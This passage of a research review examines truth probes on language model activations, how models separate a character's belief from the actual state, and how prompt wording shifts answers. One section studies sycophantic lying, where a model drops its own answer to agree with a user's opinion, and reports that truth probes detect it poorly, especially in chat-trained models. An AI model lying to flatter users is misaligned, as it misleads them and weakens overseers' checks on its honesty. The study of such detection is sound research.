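Plots of the activations suggest that they still encoded the sentiment. The texts separated mainly by Alice's verdict, and within each group the positive and negative reviews formed subgroups. Logistic regression trained with labels also did well, but Farquhar and colleagues measured its accuracy on its training data, which a probe with thousands of weights can fit easily.

#### Rewording the prompt

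Farquhar and colleagues also changed the instructions for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt asked whether a proposed answer was true or false. A second prompt told the model to treat each question literally, as one about the real world, and to avoid common myths. A third presented the same text as instructions given to a Professor Smith.

In Chinchilla, both additions made the label-free probes more accurate and separated true from false more clearly in plots of the activations. The literal version had no professor, so the effect didn't require naming a character. The results were less consistent in the instruction-trained T5, and probe accuracy in T5-11B stayed mostly at chance.

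They treat the added text as an irrelevant detail of the prompt. But an instruction to describe the real world is relevant to questions about myths, and it resembles "answer from your own knowledge". The improvement suggests that such an instruction can make truth more prominent in the activations. A label-free method tends to find whatever is most prominent, so the result doesn't show that the truth direction itself changed.

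Labels alone don't solve the problem, since the labelled probes that Schouten and colleagues later tested also responded to irrelevant context.

### A character's belief and the actual state

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, separated the two with labels. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. After the story comes a statement about what the pitcher contains:

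| Version | "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" | "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | True, and Noor believes it | False, and Noor doesn't believe it |
| Noor misses the swap | True, but Noor doesn't believe it | False, but Noor believes it |

Noor's belief and the actual state occur in all four combinations, so a probe for the actual state can't be mistaken for a probe for Noor's belief. All four combinations also occur when an experiment mixes passages that agree with world knowledge and passages that contradict it.

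Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, at the last token of the statement. Probes on many heads outside the earliest layers could predict the actual state. Most heads gave no better than chance accuracy on the character's belief, but a group in the middle layers gave over 80%. A single probe could recover the combination of the two labels from some individual heads. This is direct evidence that a model can store both the actual state and the character's belief at the same token.

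The way the stories are written may have made the actual state easier to read. In both versions of Noor's story, the pitcher ends up containing the milk mentioned last, so a probe could succeed by matching the statement to that word. Noor's belief also depends on whether Noor saw the swap.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model used these representations by pushing its activations towards the combination "the character believes it, but it is false". The table shows how often two models then correctly answered questions about a character's belief.

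| Model | Character sees the change | Character misses the change | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering clearly helped Mistral. In DeepSeek it mostly reduced errors on one version while increasing them on the other, which could happen if steering simply favoured the outdated answer. Steering Mistral only towards "the character believes it" had almost no effect.

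*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to more models and prompts and added control tasks. Larger and fine-tuned models represented beliefs better, but rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could still damage the representation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the representation of the actual state is fairly stable and that rewording mainly affects the representation of other people's beliefs. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) repeated the probing in models that also process video and again found that many attention heads captured the character's belief.

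In all of this work, the story supplies the actual state. No model learned in training what Noor's pitcher contains, so the probe for the actual state reads a kind of passage truth. In the France example, by contrast, the fact that competes with Bob's belief comes from the model's memory.

### Storing a value and choosing whose it is

Reading both states from the activations doesn't explain how a model picks one to report. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied this choice in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completed "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

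They first learned a small set of directions that controlled the colour in answers about Anna's belief. The same directions worked about 90% as well for answers about reality, so the directions encode a colour but not whether it belongs to Anna's belief or to reality.

The model selected between belief and reality at the last token of the question. Copying another small set of directions from a prompt about a different object switched the answer from reality to Anna's belief in every case. The answer was never the other prompt's colour, so the copied directions changed which value the model reported without supplying the value itself. A separate, nearly perpendicular set switched answers back to reality.

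Steele and colleagues also removed these directions during ordinary runs, without copying anything. In OLMo-2-7B, this cut correct answers about belief from 96% to 0%, while removing random directions changed almost nothing. A dormant pathway is therefore an unlikely explanation here, though it is the main worry about Minder and colleagues' source-selection direction.

Two other results are relevant to what a truth probe would find. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe at the colour word could distinguish perfectly, from the first layer onwards, whether the word described the belief or reality. The probe may only have detected the nearby word "believes", but even so, the representation of "London" in Bob's sentence should contain a similar signal. When the question named neither perspective ("The cup is"), the models gave the real colour 75% to 100% of the time.

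Steele and colleagues' companion study of paintings and other contexts found that both colours also remain readable when the text mentions the cup again. Probes on Qwen2.5-3B recovered the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted colour with 94%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The separation isn't always complete. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) asked OLMo-2-13B about a character who always knows where an object is. The model's answers still shifted with what another character knew, and with the use of verbs such as "thinks", which don't imply that the belief is true.

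### How wording moves answers

Attributing a claim to someone can make a model less likely to accept it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters on 3,462 false claims, each worded in 19 ways, for a total of 65,778 prompts. For the claim that London is the capital of France, they asked whether Paris is the capital and, separately, whether London is. A model counted as persuaded only if it answered "No" to the first question and "Yes" to the second, so a model that always answered "Yes" would not count.

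| Wording | Example | Effect, averaged over models |
|---|---|---|
| Imperative | Remember that London is the capital of France. | Among the most persuasive |
| Authority | According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London. | Among the most persuasive |
| Talking to a child | Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London. | Among the most persuasive |
| Belief report | My brother believes the capital of France is London. | Among the least persuasive |
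| Uncertainty | The capital of France might be London. | Among the least persuasive |

Larger and instruction-trained models tended to resist the false claims more.

Belief reports have a weak effect, while the "in Bob's opinion" prompt described earlier succeeds, because the two were tested with different questions. Du and colleagues asked about France, for which a brother's opinion is poor evidence, whereas the opinion prompt is about what Bob thinks. Attributing a claim to someone can therefore raise the rate of "London" when the question is about that person's opinion and lower it when the question is about France, as it should if the model distinguishes the claim from the report that someone believes it.

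Whether attribution weakens a claim probably depends on the verb and the credibility of the source, since "According to the World Factbook" names a source without weakening the claim. Besides changing the proposition, presenting a passage as Bob's opinion may therefore make it less credible, much as a warning that the passage may contain errors would.

Who holds the belief also matters. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found that models confirmed a false belief more readily when the prompt attributed it to a third party ("James believes that…") than when it attributed it to the user. A named stranger is therefore a better choice than "I" for an opinion prompt. Du and colleagues measured only answers, so their results don't show whether wording that changes the answer also changes a truth probe's output.

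### Facts in fiction and opinions from users

A story is another context with its own facts, and Ying and colleagues tested whether fictional and factual truth share a direction. Their fictional statements included "Peter Pan can fly" and its denial, and their factual ones included statements about the number of human chromosomes. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on either kind worked well on the other. When they searched for directions one at a time, they found several that worked for factual, fictional and definitional statements together, and others that worked for only one kind.

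So a probe trained on facts can also detect truth within a context that the sentence only implies. The same direction could plausibly mark "In Bob's opinion, the capital of France is London" as true. But "Peter Pan can fly" doesn't conflict with any fact about the real world, and the model learned it in training. The experiment includes no sentence that is true in a story but false in reality, and no story in the prompt.

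Their data on sycophantic lying comes closer to a conflict. Probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on this data.

In each of Ying and colleagues' pairs, a user claims expertise and gives an opinion on a science question. Suppose the model's original answer is D. In the dishonest example, the user prefers A and the model answers A. In the honest one, the user prefers D and the model answers D. Both replies agree with the user, so a probe that tracked the user's opinion would score them equally and have an AUROC of 0.5. A probe that tracked whether the reply matched the model's original answer should reach 1. The result is consistent with probes that followed the user's opinion, but a probe that detected nothing relevant would also score 0.5.

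Training a model for chat made truth probes worse at detecting sycophantic lying. Probes trained on four of the other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but 0.59 and 0.62, respectively, in the chat versions. A user's opinion may therefore interfere most with a truth probe in models trained to obey an opinion prompt.

### Is opinion framing cleaner?

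Opinion framing has an advantage over "answer from the passage" because obedience and truth don't conflict. "London" is both the prescribed answer and a true reply about Bob's opinion, so a probe that doesn't distinguish the two shouldn't reverse. But a high score for that reply doesn't show whether the model still represents Paris as the capital of France.

Presenting a passage as someone's opinion may limit its effect on a model's internal representation of truth. Models can represent a character's belief separately from the actual state of the world, and they usually answer according to the facts when a question names no perspective. Reports of what someone believes rarely change their answers about the world.

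The opinion could affect more than the answer about Bob. In *Not One Belief* (2026), researchers fitted a truth probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answer and froze it. After the user spoke again, the probe's output moved with whichever answer the model kept. Persona prompts have a milder effect, which is weaker still when the character is only implied. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, 32 biographical questions and answers that named no one shifted the truth probe about half as much as an explicit persona prompt did (0.46 against 0.86 on the probe's scale). In both studies, though, the model was speaking for itself or as the character, which is different from reporting what Bob thinks.

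The missing experiment would apply a world-truth probe to plain statements that follow a passage presented as someone's opinion. One prompt would state that the capital of France is London, and another would attribute the same claim to Bob. Both would continue with the same statements about Paris, London and Rome, and the researcher would apply frozen and refitted probes at the end of each statement. The test should use only facts for which the model answers "London" when asked what Bob thinks and "Paris" when asked about France. Adding a second speaker who names Rome would show whether merely mentioning a city raises the probe's score for statements about it.

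If Paris kept its lead after Bob's version but lost it after the plain one, presenting the passage as Bob's opinion would preserve the truth signal as well as get the passage's answer. If the lead shrank equally after both, the opinion framing would still be a good way to get the passage's answer, but it would disturb the truth signal as much as the plain passage does.
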